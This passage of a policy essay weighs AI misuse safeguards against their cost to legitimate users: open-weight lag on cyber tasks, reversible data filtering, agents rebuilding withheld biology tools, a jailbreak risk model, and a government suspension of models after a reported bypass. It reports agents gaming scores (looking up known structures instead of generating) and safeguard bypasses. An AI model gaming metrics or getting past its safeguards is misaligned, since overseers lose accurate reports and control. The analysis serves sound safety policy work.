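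The same cap applies to legitimate users. When hosted models refused to help Hugging Face's responders, the harm was limited to the time the responders spent switching to GLM‑5.2 and anything that model did worse. But unlike criminals, hospital staff may have to follow rules about which models they can use, so they may be unable to switch.

### How far open-weight models lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to its *Open-weight models*, as of 29 May 2026 the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT‑5 and GPT‑5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

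A lag of this kind measures how long ago a closed model reached the score an open-weight model has now. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Gemini 3 Pro had scored higher five months earlier. But three days after Kimi K2.6 appeared, OpenAI released GPT‑5.5, which scored 158.2, and we can't infer from the five-month lag when an open-weight model would reach that level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) draws the same distinction using another index. In June 2026, GLM‑5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older, while Claude Fable 5 scored 60.

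Public tests may also make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that held for Epoch's figure, the gap would be nearly eight months rather than four. The analysis also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often access open models through outside hosting companies, which may serve degraded versions.

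A general score can hide large differences between fields. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measures cyberattack capability separately. It compares two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones on 70 tasks and a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The tasks span four levels of difficulty, and the hardest call for a specialist with ten years' experience. The simulated attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert around 20 hours.

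| Open-weight model | Separate tasks | Simulated network attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM‑5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4‑Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. This range slightly understates DeepSeek's lag, because on the simulated network its model did worse than a model seven months older that was not the strongest of its time. AISI gives the network results less weight because it had fewer exercises of that kind. The network also had no active defenders, so the comparison is better evidence of the models' relative ability than of what they could do to a real hospital.

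Attackers who wait for an open-weight model also pay less. At list prices, a full run at the network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM‑5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4‑Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals with little effort.

A stronger open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was already on its way. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and its American counterpart, rated it significantly below the newest closed models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model did better than GLM‑5.2 and helped with exploits and offensive operations without refusing.

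If a lag of four to seven months also held for GPT‑6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, an open-weight model would match its cyber abilities between January and April 2027. This estimate is rough at best, because AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026, and Astra came after those. AISI also says its figures can't be applied to other capabilities, so they can't be used to estimate the lag for biology, where the potential harm is greatest.

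### Leaving the knowledge out

Most safeguards don't survive an open release. A user can delete a classifier, and a little further training usually undoes a model's refusals. The remaining hope is to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data so that the model doesn't learn it.

Filtering dangerous material out of training data has had some success in experiments with language models. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On a test of harmful capabilities, the filtered model's advantage over random guessing fell by 33%, while its useful abilities survived. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, reports that a model trained on filtered biology data withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore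 what was missing. That is far more than other safeguards on open models had withstood, but by a later calculation, one such training run costs only about $50 in computing for someone who already has suitable texts.

That calculation comes from *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), one of two studies that AISI announced on 26 October 2026. A protein language model learns from millions of protein sequences to predict missing parts of a protein, and biologists use such models to estimate a mutation's effects. Developers usually publish the models' parameters, and some already leave viral proteins out of the training data as a precaution.

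Maiwald and colleagues tested that precaution by training models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. The strictest filter removed every viral protein and its close relatives from other organisms, and the loosest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. They then compared each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size on viral and non-viral proteins.

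The filter mainly affected performance on viral proteins. In one test, each model ranked mutations by their likely effect, and the researchers compared the ranking with laboratory measurements, scoring perfect agreement as 1 and no agreement as 0. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 when viral proteins were removed from the training data. On non-viral proteins, the two gains were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231. Filtering also had a larger effect on bigger models, which is desirable in a safeguard because bigger models are more useful.

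Most of the average loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. On nine experiments with the family that includes influenza, the largest filtered model's score fell by just 0.018. Filtering tended to lower scores most where the unfiltered model had done well, so the small loss for influenza may only mean that the model had little ability to remove.

Further training on the withheld proteins undid the filter's effect, returning models of every size to the unfiltered level of performance or close to it. At the study's prices, full recovery on the most expensive test cost roughly $1 for a model with 150 million parameters, $15 for one with 650 million and $47 to $79 for the largest. If the cost rose in proportion to size, restoring a model a hundred times larger than the largest would cost about $5,000 to $8,000. The cost could rise faster, as it did between the two smaller sizes,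 but an organised group could afford several times that sum.

These prices cover only computing, not the skill to train a model or the work of assembling the data, though most of the relevant protein data is public. They are also based on how well a model predicts things about viruses, which falls short of the ability to cause harm. The study covers one family of models, with one training run for each combination of size and filter.

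The findings on data controls are more encouraging. Training on other viral families did not make models good at a family they had never seen, so keeping the most sensitive data out of circulation might offer protection even if the models are public. The protection would be partial, because later training on permitted, non-viral data closed between a third and two-thirds of the gap on some tests.

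### Rebuilding a tool from its description

If filtering an open tool doesn't last, its developer can keep the tool on private servers and choose who uses it. Carter and Butchello (2026) recommend this, with several tiers of access, in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*. *Managed access* is their term for, essentially, verified access applied to specialised biological software. They argue that it makes illegitimate use less likely and provides a basis for overseeing what users do. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, likewise urges developers of such tools to check users' identities, because an AI agent that programs well can restore some of what a filter removed.

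But scientists who withhold a tool often publish a paper about it, and the same agents might be able to rebuild the tool from the paper. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), the second study AISI announced in October, tested this on three tools. One was a program for designing drug-like molecules, whose code has never been public and whose name the researchers withhold. The other two were the well-known public tools ProteinMPNN, which finds a protein sequence to fit a given shape, and RFdiffusion3, which generates new protein shapes.

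Four AI models, two of them open-weight, worked as coding agents without internet access. Each had 12 hours on one modest graphics chip, the training data, and either the paper's abstract or its full text. Each made three attempts per tool under each condition, 72 in all. Muthupandiyan and colleagues scored the rebuilt tool on one main function, as a percentage of the original's score. Averages with the full paper were:

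| Agent | Molecule design tool | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.7% | 109.5% | 22.8% |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.6%, by looking up known structures |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 99.2% | 92.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8‑2.4T (open-weight) | 99.9% | 76.7% | 18.2% |

An attempt cost $13 on average for the molecule tool, $19 for ProteinMPNN and $31 for RFdiffusion3. For comparison, rebuilding AlphaFold2, a program that predicts protein structures, took dozens of academics.

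The high scores somewhat overstate what the agents achieved. The molecule tool's score was the share of its output that was chemically valid. Every agent managed this, but the score did not measure whether a molecule does anything useful. A result above 100% means the agent concentrated on the one number the test measured. On RFdiffusion3, GPT‑5.6 Sol submitted programs that looked up known protein structures instead of generating new ones. Claude Opus 5 reached 60% once, but almost all the shapes it produced lacked a structural element that is common in natural proteins. No agent clearly rebuilt RFdiffusion3, though the 12-hour limit may have made that impossible, since the tool's own training code scored 0% when run for the same time.

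Some of the agents may also have memorized the public code during training. An automated check found clear or suggestive signs of this in 17 of the 24 ProteinMPNN attempts, but in only 3 of the 24 attempts on the closed tool. The closed tool is therefore the fairer test of whether withholding code works, though its scoring was too easy to show much about how good the copies were.

Publishing less would have helped only a little. The average for ProteinMPNN was 84.5% with just the abstract, compared with 92.2% with the whole paper. For the other two tools, having the whole paper made no clear difference. The training data may have mattered more. The researchers supplied it in every attempt, and an outsider trying to copy a tool built on private data would not have it.

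Managed access therefore looks weak for a simple tool whose training data is public, and stronger for a complex tool or one built on data that nobody else holds. Anyone with a copy escapes both the entry check and the oversight that Carter and Butchello value. Safeguards on the coding agents add little, because although Claude Fable 5 refused the task, Kimi K3 accepted it, and its copies of two of the three tools did nearly as well as the originals. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the large developers support, warns that agents could weaken any rule that relies mainly on restricting single tools or datasets.

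### Using the delay

If friction on a capability fades within months or a few years, preventing its spread may be the wrong goal. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues this in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts that capable models could help people commit massively harmful attacks, and that some people will try. But she disagrees with Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who conclude from those premises that governments should keep such models from malicious users indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model parameters and building safeguards into the models.

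Toner's argument depends on the difference between a policy aimed at the frontier, meaning whatever the best models can do at the time, and one aimed at a fixed level of capability, such as enough to help a novice attack a power grid. Reaching the frontier costs more every year, so only a few organisations can do it and a government can watch them. A fixed level, however, gets cheaper to reach every year. Toner writes that a task which once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later. Misuse is a problem of fixed levels, because the power grid doesn't become safer when better models appear elsewhere.

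She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would end up watching everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more invasive and less effective.

Toner would use the time differently, to prepare society for attackers who have the capability. She calls the period between the first clear warning of a capability and its general availability an *adaptation buffer*. For cyberattacks, preparing could mean training the operators of critical infrastructure and building the newest models' abilities into widely used defensive software. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and preparing to produce vaccines quickly. Developers can lengthen the buffer by testing early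 enough to see a capability coming, or by delaying open releases.

She acknowledges that this may not work, because the buffer may be too short, the defences may be too hard to build, or a new technique may suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. The lags that Epoch AI and AISI measured in 2026 strengthen her case against indefinite control. They also make her remedy harder to carry out, since defenders may get four to seven months, whereas she wrote of months or years.

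*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader case for adaptation. It argues that controlling which systems people build and share becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. The paper proposes complementing it with measures that reduce the harm from a capability once it has spread, which can help people avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. A hospital's backups, for example, are a remedy that works equally well whichever model an intruder used.

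Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think the model is usually the wrong place for a defence against misuse because it often lacks the context to judge a request. Email filters, for example, can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it. They also argue that a policy of preventing spread is hard to enforce, concentrates power in a few companies and leaves society brittle, because people who have relied on a single barrier have no other protection when it fails. They prefer many overlapping defences, and they want defenders to have capable models too.

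### The case for restricting anyway

People who favour restriction can accept much of this and still want strong safeguards, because defences take time to build and a delay provides that time. AISI describes the lag of open-weight models as preparation time for defenders who already have the best closed models. Toner herself supports what she calls "precautionary friction", in which developers keep their newest models private and comparable open models follow months or years later. She suspects that many people who advocate preventing spread really want a delay of a year or two, in which case the dispute is partly about words.

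Disagreement remains over biological weapons, where defences are slow and a single attack could be catastrophic. Those who favour restriction conclude that controls should be stricter and last longer for biology than for cybersecurity, even if they seriously hinder legitimate research.

Slow defences are a good reason to want a long delay, but they don't make one easier to achieve. If an open-weight model can give the same help next year, a hosted model's strict safeguards will stop adding friction then. American limits on encryption exports likewise stopped adding friction for anyone who could find a foreign product. Restrictions are more likely to cause a long delay where something besides the model is scarce, such as private data, laboratory skill or made-to-order DNA. Some of these restrictions, such as requiring DNA suppliers to screen their orders, could also take effect much sooner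 than a new vaccine.

### What six months are worth

Suppose a new model can break into a system that 1,000 hospitals use. Safeguards keep attackers from using this ability for six months, after which an open-weight model makes it available to anyone. The hospitals patch their systems at a steady rate, and the last one finishes after three, six or twelve months. Each month that attackers could break into one unpatched hospital counts as one hospital-month of exposure.

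| Time until the last hospital has patched | No delay | Six-month delay, patching starts at once | Six-month delay, patching starts three months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1,500 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 months | 3,000 | 0 | 750 |
| 12 months | 6,000 | 1,500 | 3,375 |

If the hospitals need three months, the delay makes legitimate users put up with the safeguards for twice as long as the patching requires. If they need six, the delay prevents all the exposure as long as nobody starts late. If they need twelve, the delay prevents the most exposure of the three cases, 4,500 hospital-months, but half of the hospitals are still open to attack when it ends.

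If hospitals have twelve months to patch, starting three months late more than doubles the exposure that remains. If they wait until attackers have the model, the delay doesn't help them at all. A safeguard can cause this if it also keeps the hospitals' engineers from finding the flaw, so a developer that relies on delay has to give defenders access early.

The length of the lag matters just as much, and the two ends of AISI's range lead to very different exposure for defenders who work slowly. In the twelve-month case with a prompt start, a seven-month lag would leave about 1,040 hospital-months of exposure, while a four-month lag would leave about 2,670.

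Harm can differ from exposure because attackers may target the hospitals that patch last. Some defences also arrive all at once. If a vaccine takes five years and protects nobody until it is ready, delaying attackers' access to the capability by six months shortens the unprotected period from 60 months to 54.

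## Setting the level and revising it

A developer may know how much friction its safeguard adds, how much it burdens legitimate users and how long it will last, and still not know whether the level of friction is right. Clymer and colleagues offer a risk model that connects these measurements to a decision. It uses a red team's measurement of the effort needed to evade the safeguard to estimate the expected harm each year.

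### From evasion cost to expected harm

The risk model covers novices who work alone with less than $30,000. Someone counts as making an attempt only after spending more than two weeks on it. Experts on the threat estimate four quantities:

- *a*, the number of attempts per year;
- *D*, the average damage from a successful attempt, in money or in lives;
- *f(t)*, how long attackers persist, given as the share of attempts that end at each time *t*;
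- *p_none(t)*, the chance that someone who spends time *t* succeeds without the AI model.

With the help of capability tests, the experts also estimate *p_pre(t)*, the chance of success with an unguarded AI model. In words, the calculation is:

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

Attackers who persist longer have a better chance, so the average has to weight each length of attempt by how common it is. The integrals below do this, and *p_post(t)* is the chance of success with the safeguards on:

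- Harm without the AI model: R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt
- Harm with the guarded AI model: R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt
- Uplift: U = R_post − R_none

Nobody can measure *p_post* directly. Clymer and colleagues derive it by assuming that safeguards only make an attacker's progress arrive later:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here *r* is a number of requests, *Q* is how many the attacker can use per week, and *E(r)* is the time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards. Suppose an attacker uses 10 requests a week and needs 40. With an unguarded AI model, that takes four weeks. If bypassing the safeguards for those 40 requests takes another six weeks, the attacker reaches the same chance of success after ten weeks, provided they haven't given up by then.

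### An invented case

Suppose attackers make 10 attempts a year. Seven last 4 weeks, an average of 2.5 last 12 weeks, and one every two years lasts 50 weeks. Each week of work adds 0.05 percentage points to the chance of success without the AI model and 0.5 points with it. Attackers choose whichever route gives them the better chance.

The table compares two safeguards. One takes six weeks to bypass, after which the attacker can use the AI model without restriction. The other can't be bypassed permanently, but it makes every request take twice as long.

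| | From 4-week attempts | From 12-week attempts | From 50-week attempts | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 0.014D | 0.015D | 0.0125D | 0.0415D |
| Unguarded AI model | 0.14D | 0.15D | 0.125D | 0.415D |
| Six weeks to bypass, once | 0.014D | 0.075D | 0.11D | 0.199D |
| Every request takes twice as long | 0.07D | 0.075D | 0.0625D | 0.2075D |

The two safeguards prevent almost the same amount of harm, but from different people. The six-week delay removes the whole uplift of anyone who gives up within a month. It hardly affects the most persistent attackers, who lose six weeks out of 50. They make 5% of the attempts and account for 55% of the harm that remains. The per-request delay halves the harm from every group, so it would be a much better choice if most attackers were persistent.

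It is also more durable, because attackers have no reusable bypass to share. If someone publishes the six-week bypass, expected harm returns to nearly 0.415D a year for as long as the bypass works.

### When a safeguard is worth its cost

A safeguard pays for itself when the harm it prevents exceeds what it costs legitimate users. Suppose the six-week safeguard costs them $200 million a year in lost time and abandoned work. It prevents 0.415D − 0.199D = 0.216D, so it is worth having if:

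D > $200 million ÷ 0.216 ≈ $926 million

A biological attack that killed thousands of people would far exceed that figure, while a break-in at a single hospital probably would not.

The developer should use the same calculation to decide on each further increase in friction. If the bypass took 12 weeks, expected harm would fall to 0.124D, because only the 50-week attackers would still gain from the AI model. This would prevent a further 0.075D of expected harm, so if it cost legitimate users another $200 million, it would be worthwhile only if D exceeded about $2.67 billion. If D is between $926 million and $2.67 billion, the six-week safeguard is the best of the three choices.

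The calculation so far treats defenders as equally well protected with or without the safeguard. But if the safeguard stops hospital engineers from finding flaws in their own systems, attackers will succeed more often. If each attempt becomes 20% more likely to succeed, expected harm with the safeguard rises from 0.199D to about 0.239D, and the break-even damage rises from $926 million to about $1.14 billion. If slower defence raised attackers' chances of success by more than about 109%, the safeguard would cause more harm than it prevented, whatever the value of D.

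Early access for defenders, by contrast, lowers the break-even damage. If it made attempts 20% less likely to succeed while the safeguard was on, the break-even damage would fall to about $782 million. It would probably fall further, since engineers with verified access would no longer bear the cost of false refusals.

Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that sets a limit on expected harm, based on the danger levels in its safety policy, and keeps its estimate below that limit whatever the burden on legitimate users. This rule can conflict with the break-even rule. If D is $1 billion, the six-week safeguard passes the break-even test because it prevents $216 million of harm for $200 million, but it leaves an uplift of about $158 million a year. A developer with a limit of $100 million would have to move to the 12-week version, imposing another $200 million of costs to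 prevent $75 million of harm.

For fraud or ordinary break-ins, the break-even rule seems better, because a fixed limit would waste money. For weapons that could kill on a large scale, a fixed limit is easier to defend, because the people killed can't share in the benefits that others got from the AI model, and a developer that underestimated D can't correct the mistake afterwards.

### Where the risk model is weak

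Most of the inputs are guesses. If there is one attempt a year instead of 10, the break-even damage rises from $926 million to $9.26 billion, and no one knows the number of attempts to within a factor of 10. Clymer and colleagues call their own model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They argue that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none, but that a developer should be wary of any conclusion that depends on its details.

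Some conclusions hold even when the estimates behind them are wrong. Suppose 10% of attackers, rather than 5%, persist for 50 weeks, and 65%, rather than 70%, stop after four. The break-even damage falls only from $926 million to $901 million, but the harm that remains with the safeguard on rises by more than half, from 0.199D to 0.308D. A developer that applies the break-even rule can therefore use a rough estimate of how many attackers are patient, whereas one that has promised to keep harm below a limit needs a more accurate one.

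The risk model also assumes that an AI model affects risk only through time. But an AI model might also make a successful attack more damaging, as one at Anthropic's CB‑2 threshold could by helping to develop a novel weapon. Safeguards can also reduce the number of attempts, which the calculation holds fixed. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe reports the worst offenders to the police, and some people will never start if they expect to be reported. If releasing the AI model unguarded doubled the attempts to 20 a year while the guarded version left them at 10, the six-week safeguard would prevent 0.631D, and would be worth its cost once D exceeded about $317 million.

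Clymer and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions are false, but say a developer can make all of them cautious. For damage, a developer could use the higher figure for attacks with AI help. Caution works less well for the break-even rule, because an exaggerated D makes needless friction look worthwhile.

Clymer and colleagues leave open the most serious gap, which is harm that takes only a few requests. Their calculation assumes that no novice succeeds in under two weeks and that nobody benefits from more than a fixed number of answers a day. Neither assumption holds when people can use an agent as fast as Claude Code. Clymer and colleagues also rely on expert judgement that serious harm can come only from novices following one known path, so the risk from trained teams needs a separate assessment.

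### Revising the level

The developer described by Clymer and colleagues releases the AI model only if the estimated harm is below the limit, and keeps the red team working after release. If the developer later estimates that harm will exceed the limit, it has one month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, to restrict access.

The one-month deadline is admittedly arbitrary, but the invented case shows how much a deadline can reduce expected harm. A published bypass that works all year brings expected harm back to nearly 0.415D. If the developer closes it after a month, only about a twelfth of the year's attacking effort benefits from it. Expected harm for that month is about 0.035D, compared with 0.017D if the safeguard had held.

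Finding new bypasses depends on people having a reason to report them. After its models returned in July, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting bypasses of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* praises the programme for letting anyone take part without a confidentiality agreement, but points out that it pays nothing and excludes biology. The article adds that most other developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

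All three policies guard against too little friction. None of them would show a developer that a safeguard has become pointless, because the estimate leaves out the burden on legitimate users. A complete set of triggers has to include some for reducing friction as well as adding it. The table gives some examples.

| What the developer observes | What changes in the calculation | Response |
|---|---|---|
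| A universal jailbreak appears in public | Evasion cost falls towards zero for everyone | Close it, and restrict access if no fix works in time |
| Red teams need less time with each round of tests | Forecast harm approaches the limit | Strengthen the safeguard before harm reaches the limit |
| An agent can do in a day what used to take weeks | Attackers finish before anyone can respond | Restrict the capability in advance |
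| An open-weight model gives the same help | The chance of success without the developer's model rises | Loosen the safeguard for that capability |
| Most of the vulnerable systems have patches | Damage or the chance of success falls | Loosen the safeguard for those flaws |
| A new classifier catches as many attacks with fewer false refusals | Only the cost to legitimate users falls | Replace the old classifier after an outside test |

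The developer should set a number for each trigger before it sees the results. Otherwise critics may object, as Mowshowitz did about Mythos 5.2, that outsiders can't tell what result would have changed the decision.

Anthropic has drafted a scale that could supply some of these numbers. It grades each bypass in cybersecurity from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each step meant to be several times more serious than the last. The grade depends on how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could find it. Reviewers can raise the calculated grade but not lower it. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start work on a fix as soon as it confirms the severity.

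A bypass that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, however easily it spreads. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let an AI model discover Log4Shell that month would have been serious, but today it would score 0 because every scanner detects the flaw. The loosening trigger for open-weight models follows the same principle, which requires a developer to keep repeating the comparison with other tools.

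Anthropic applies the same idea to what its classifiers block. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- *Prohibited uses*, such as writing ransomware, which Fable 5's classifiers should always block.
- *High-risk dual use*, such as developing exploits or finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. The classifiers should block this too, until Anthropic has better ways to limit it to people it trusts.
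- *Low-risk dual use*, such as finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic means to allow much of this, but still blocks a large part of it.
- *Benign uses*, such as debugging and incident response, which the classifiers should allow.

Under this scheme, the hospital's engineer should usually learn whether a published flaw affects her server, but she would not get a working attack to prove it. Anthropic counts the work that Hugging Face's responders were doing as benign, so the blocks they met would be errors under its rules.

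The blocked requests in the low-risk group are part of what Anthropic calls a *safety margin*, probably harmless requests that it blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. Many bypasses unlock only requests within this margin. A wide margin therefore gives the developer some warning before an attacker gets anything dangerous, but it also causes more false refusals for legitimate users. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

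Anthropic has since narrowed its safeguards. Before relaxing those for biology in August, it rewrote the rules that its classifier learns from, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and checked that the retrained classifier still caught harmful requests and dual-use research. In September, it began to let the public model find software vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them, as Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains. Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than with Fable 5.

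That figure includes interventions that disappeared because the classifier became more accurate and others that disappeared because Anthropic decided to permit work it used to block. Only the decision to permit more work adds to what an attacker can get. Two outside organisations tested the new safeguards, and Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. That does not rule out a jailbreak one severity level lower.

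Anthropic created a Life Sciences Verification Program, separate from its cybersecurity programme, that gives approved scientists looser biology safeguards on Mythos 5.1. The company enrolled the first participants together with the US government. If the checks work, the program reduces friction for legitimate users without loosening the safeguards for anyone else.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

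In June 2026 the US government overrode the developer's decision about who could use its models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners on 9 June. On the evening of 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, informed Anthropic by letter that it now needed a licence to let any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States, use either model.

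The rule applied only to foreign users, but the company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. American hospitals lost access along with foreign intelligence services.

Officials and Anthropic emphasised different reasons. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter cited the danger that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specifics about the concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a bypass. It later emerged that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit one.

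The seriousness of this bypass is still disputed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT‑5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. On that account, the bypass gave attackers nothing new and would score 0 on Anthropic's scale. The government, however, called its source a "highly credible trusted partner" and acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the bypass and disable access, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

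Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but others can test its claim because several of the models it named belong to other companies. If the claim is right, taking Fable 5 away prevented almost none of the harm the bypass could have caused, but Fable 5 could still have been unsafe. CNAS notes that, according to Anthropic's documentation, the UK AI Security Institute developed a bypass for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic work within days. Anthropic maintained at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

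Access to the models returned in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI released GPT‑5.6 the same day, also to a short list of government-approved partners. On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew all the controls, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July after almost 19 days.

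By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms in ordinary coding and debugging. It had also agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists these conditions from Lutnick's letter. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if the company failed to meet the conditions or circumstances changed.

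The remedy only loosely addresses the stated danger. A classifier that blocks one technique does little to keep a foreign intelligence service from using the model in other ways. The duty to report malicious activity is more relevant, but the company could have accepted it without a shutdown. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick justified the withdrawal by citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented". His announcement did not explain how the new classifier had reduced those risks.

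The Commerce Department made the decision alone. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads its export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in statute and based on technical facts. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases, because every safeguard in the industry has some narrow bypass.

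Users outside the dispute suffered much of the harm. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes uncertainty in the industry and among allied countries, where losing access weakened cyber capabilities. Some European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch". A hospital abroad that had built its monitoring on Fable 5 learned that its access could end in an evening, for reasons unrelated to its conduct.

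CNAS proposes a standing process to replace such improvisation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, and the National Security Agency would receive reports of bypasses, reproduce them, and try them on other companies' models. They would then grade each bypass by how widely it works, how long a task it keeps working through, how dangerous the help it unlocks is, and how many people can get that help. Higher grades would bring stronger responses, starting with a patch, then broader changes to the safeguards, then identity checks, and finally the loss of public access.

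With such a process, the government could have tested Anthropic's claim about the other models before Fable 5 went offline. If the bypass was truly dangerous, there might not have been time to test first. But the government could have restricted only the cyber capabilities while it checked, or asked Anthropic to limit access to verified customers. Either would have been a smaller step than the nationality rule, which no one could apply.

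### What the law requires

The June controls rested on export law, which Congress did not write with AI models in mind. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department used an *is-informed letter*, which notifies a single company that it needs a licence for a particular item. The law firm calls the extension of export controls to AI models, and to providing access to them, unprecedented. Such a letter can take effect at once but binds only its recipient, so it does not set how strong other companies' safeguards must be.

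Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that took the opposite approach. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require a licence or advance clearance for developing or distributing AI models. It relies on cooperation instead. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) reports that the order gave federal agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for developers to engage with the government before a release. Developers could offer the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it.

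The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The legal risk adds friction for the attacker without hindering the hospital's engineer.

Other laws regulate developers but let them choose the level of friction. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. California's frontier AI law of 2025 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. A developer that publishes a weak framework and follows it may satisfy this requirement. Neither law specifies how many hours it should take to bypass a safeguard or how many legitimate requests a safeguard may block.

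The most specific obligations may therefore be the ones Anthropic accepted in June. Anthropic made these promises to a government department, which can enforce them by taking the models away again. They apply only to Anthropic and cover security risks and reporting, but they set no limit on false refusals. An official who worries about the next bypass can press Anthropic to block more, but a biologist or a hospital has no comparable way to press for fewer false refusals.
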